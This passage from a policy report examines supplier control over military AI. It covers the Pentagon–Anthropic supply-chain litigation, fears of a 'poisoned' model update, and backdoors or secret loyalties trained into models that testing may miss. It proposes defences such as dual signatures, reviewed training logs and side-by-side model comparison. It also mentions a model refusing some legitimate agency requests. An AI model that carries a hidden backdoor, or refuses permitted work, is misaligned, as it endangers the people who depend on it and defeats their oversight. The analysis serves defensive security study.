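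Within days, Microsoft said that engineers in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud systems. Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered an investigation and an outside audit of the escort programme, and in December 2025 Congress used the annual defence act to ban access from China and other hostile countries. The ban improves security by removing people whom the Chinese government could easily pressure. But unskilled escorts are no better at checking commands from engineers in the United States. To check those commands, the Pentagon would need supervisors who understand them, or software that permits only a short list of them.

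### The dispute over Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, has produced the fullest public evidence on whether an AI company has even more power over its customers because they rely on its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court.

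The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with a military operation. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The Pentagon's concern grew after an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation overseas. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, supports the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that the military faces real uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

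Anthropic replied that it had no way to interfere with a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Its head of public-sector work testified that the company only supplies the model. The installed copy doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The two restrictions were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

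This testimony came from an interested party, but the government had good reason to rebut it and offered no evidence against it. The government's argument also changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers eventually described the threat as a "poisoned" update.

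Anthropic apparently can't switch Claude off remotely on a classified network, though this depends on how the Pentagon installed the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time.

New versions are a more serious problem. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, noted that the Pentagon had not explained why its tests would fail to expose a harmful one. One possible reason is that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. The Pentagon's worry therefore has a sound technical basis, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it pointed to no evidence that Anthropic had planted anything harmful or planned to.

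A supplier can also influence an installed model openly, through the restrictions it trains into the model. These are part of the weights, so they go wherever the model goes. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit relied heavily on this point in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The California ruling describes one such incident, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

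A refusal makes a system less available, but it falls well short of a takeover. People could still die if it came at the wrong moment. The Pentagon can look for refusals by trying the tasks it cares about, which would not work for a hidden backdoor.

### How the case stands

The courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in the case under the law on the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that this law covers hidden attacks, not a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

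On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law in that case applies to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on what the company does, not on its motive. They also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted over the contract and not over the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

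The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude off its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

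Two days later the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too.

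Whatever the courts finally decide about these laws, the Pentagon can choose another supplier, as Judge Lin acknowledged. But that supplier will also train its model without the Pentagon watching.

### The people who can replace the model

Poland signed a deal for Palantir's Maven targeting software in late November 2026, for about $300 million over five years. Its defence minister said the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and Poland would have "all the keys in our hands". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter, points out that owning the servers doesn't determine who writes and updates the software. Poland may control every login and still run whatever code and models its supplier sends.

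The engineers who train a model have an even less visible kind of access. Months before Captain Reyes first logs in, they might teach it to overlook certain trucks or, in the worst case, give it a secret loyalty. Card readers, duress codes and second approvers at the control station would all work perfectly without revealing the change, because the officers would be honest and their orders proper.

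The checks therefore have to apply where the engineers work. A company can require a second engineer to review every change to the training code and data, and record the changes in a log that neither engineer can edit. A government can ask for those records and vet the people involved. Before the dispute, the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. This clearance lets a company support classified work, but it doesn't certify what the company's models have learned.

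The buyer can also require two signatures before a new model runs, one from the supplier to show where the file came from and one from a government laboratory to show that the laboratory has tested that exact file. Neither organisation could then replace the model alone. But if the laboratory misses a backdoor, both signatures will be valid and the model will run with the backdoor in it.

For this reason, an army should keep the previous model and run the new one beside it for a while on the same video and reports. Analysts could investigate where the two disagree, and go back to the old model if the new one seems suspect. This lets the army recover from a bad replacement, but a backdoor would go unnoticed if its trigger did not appear during the comparison. The method also doesn't help with the first model the army buys, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.
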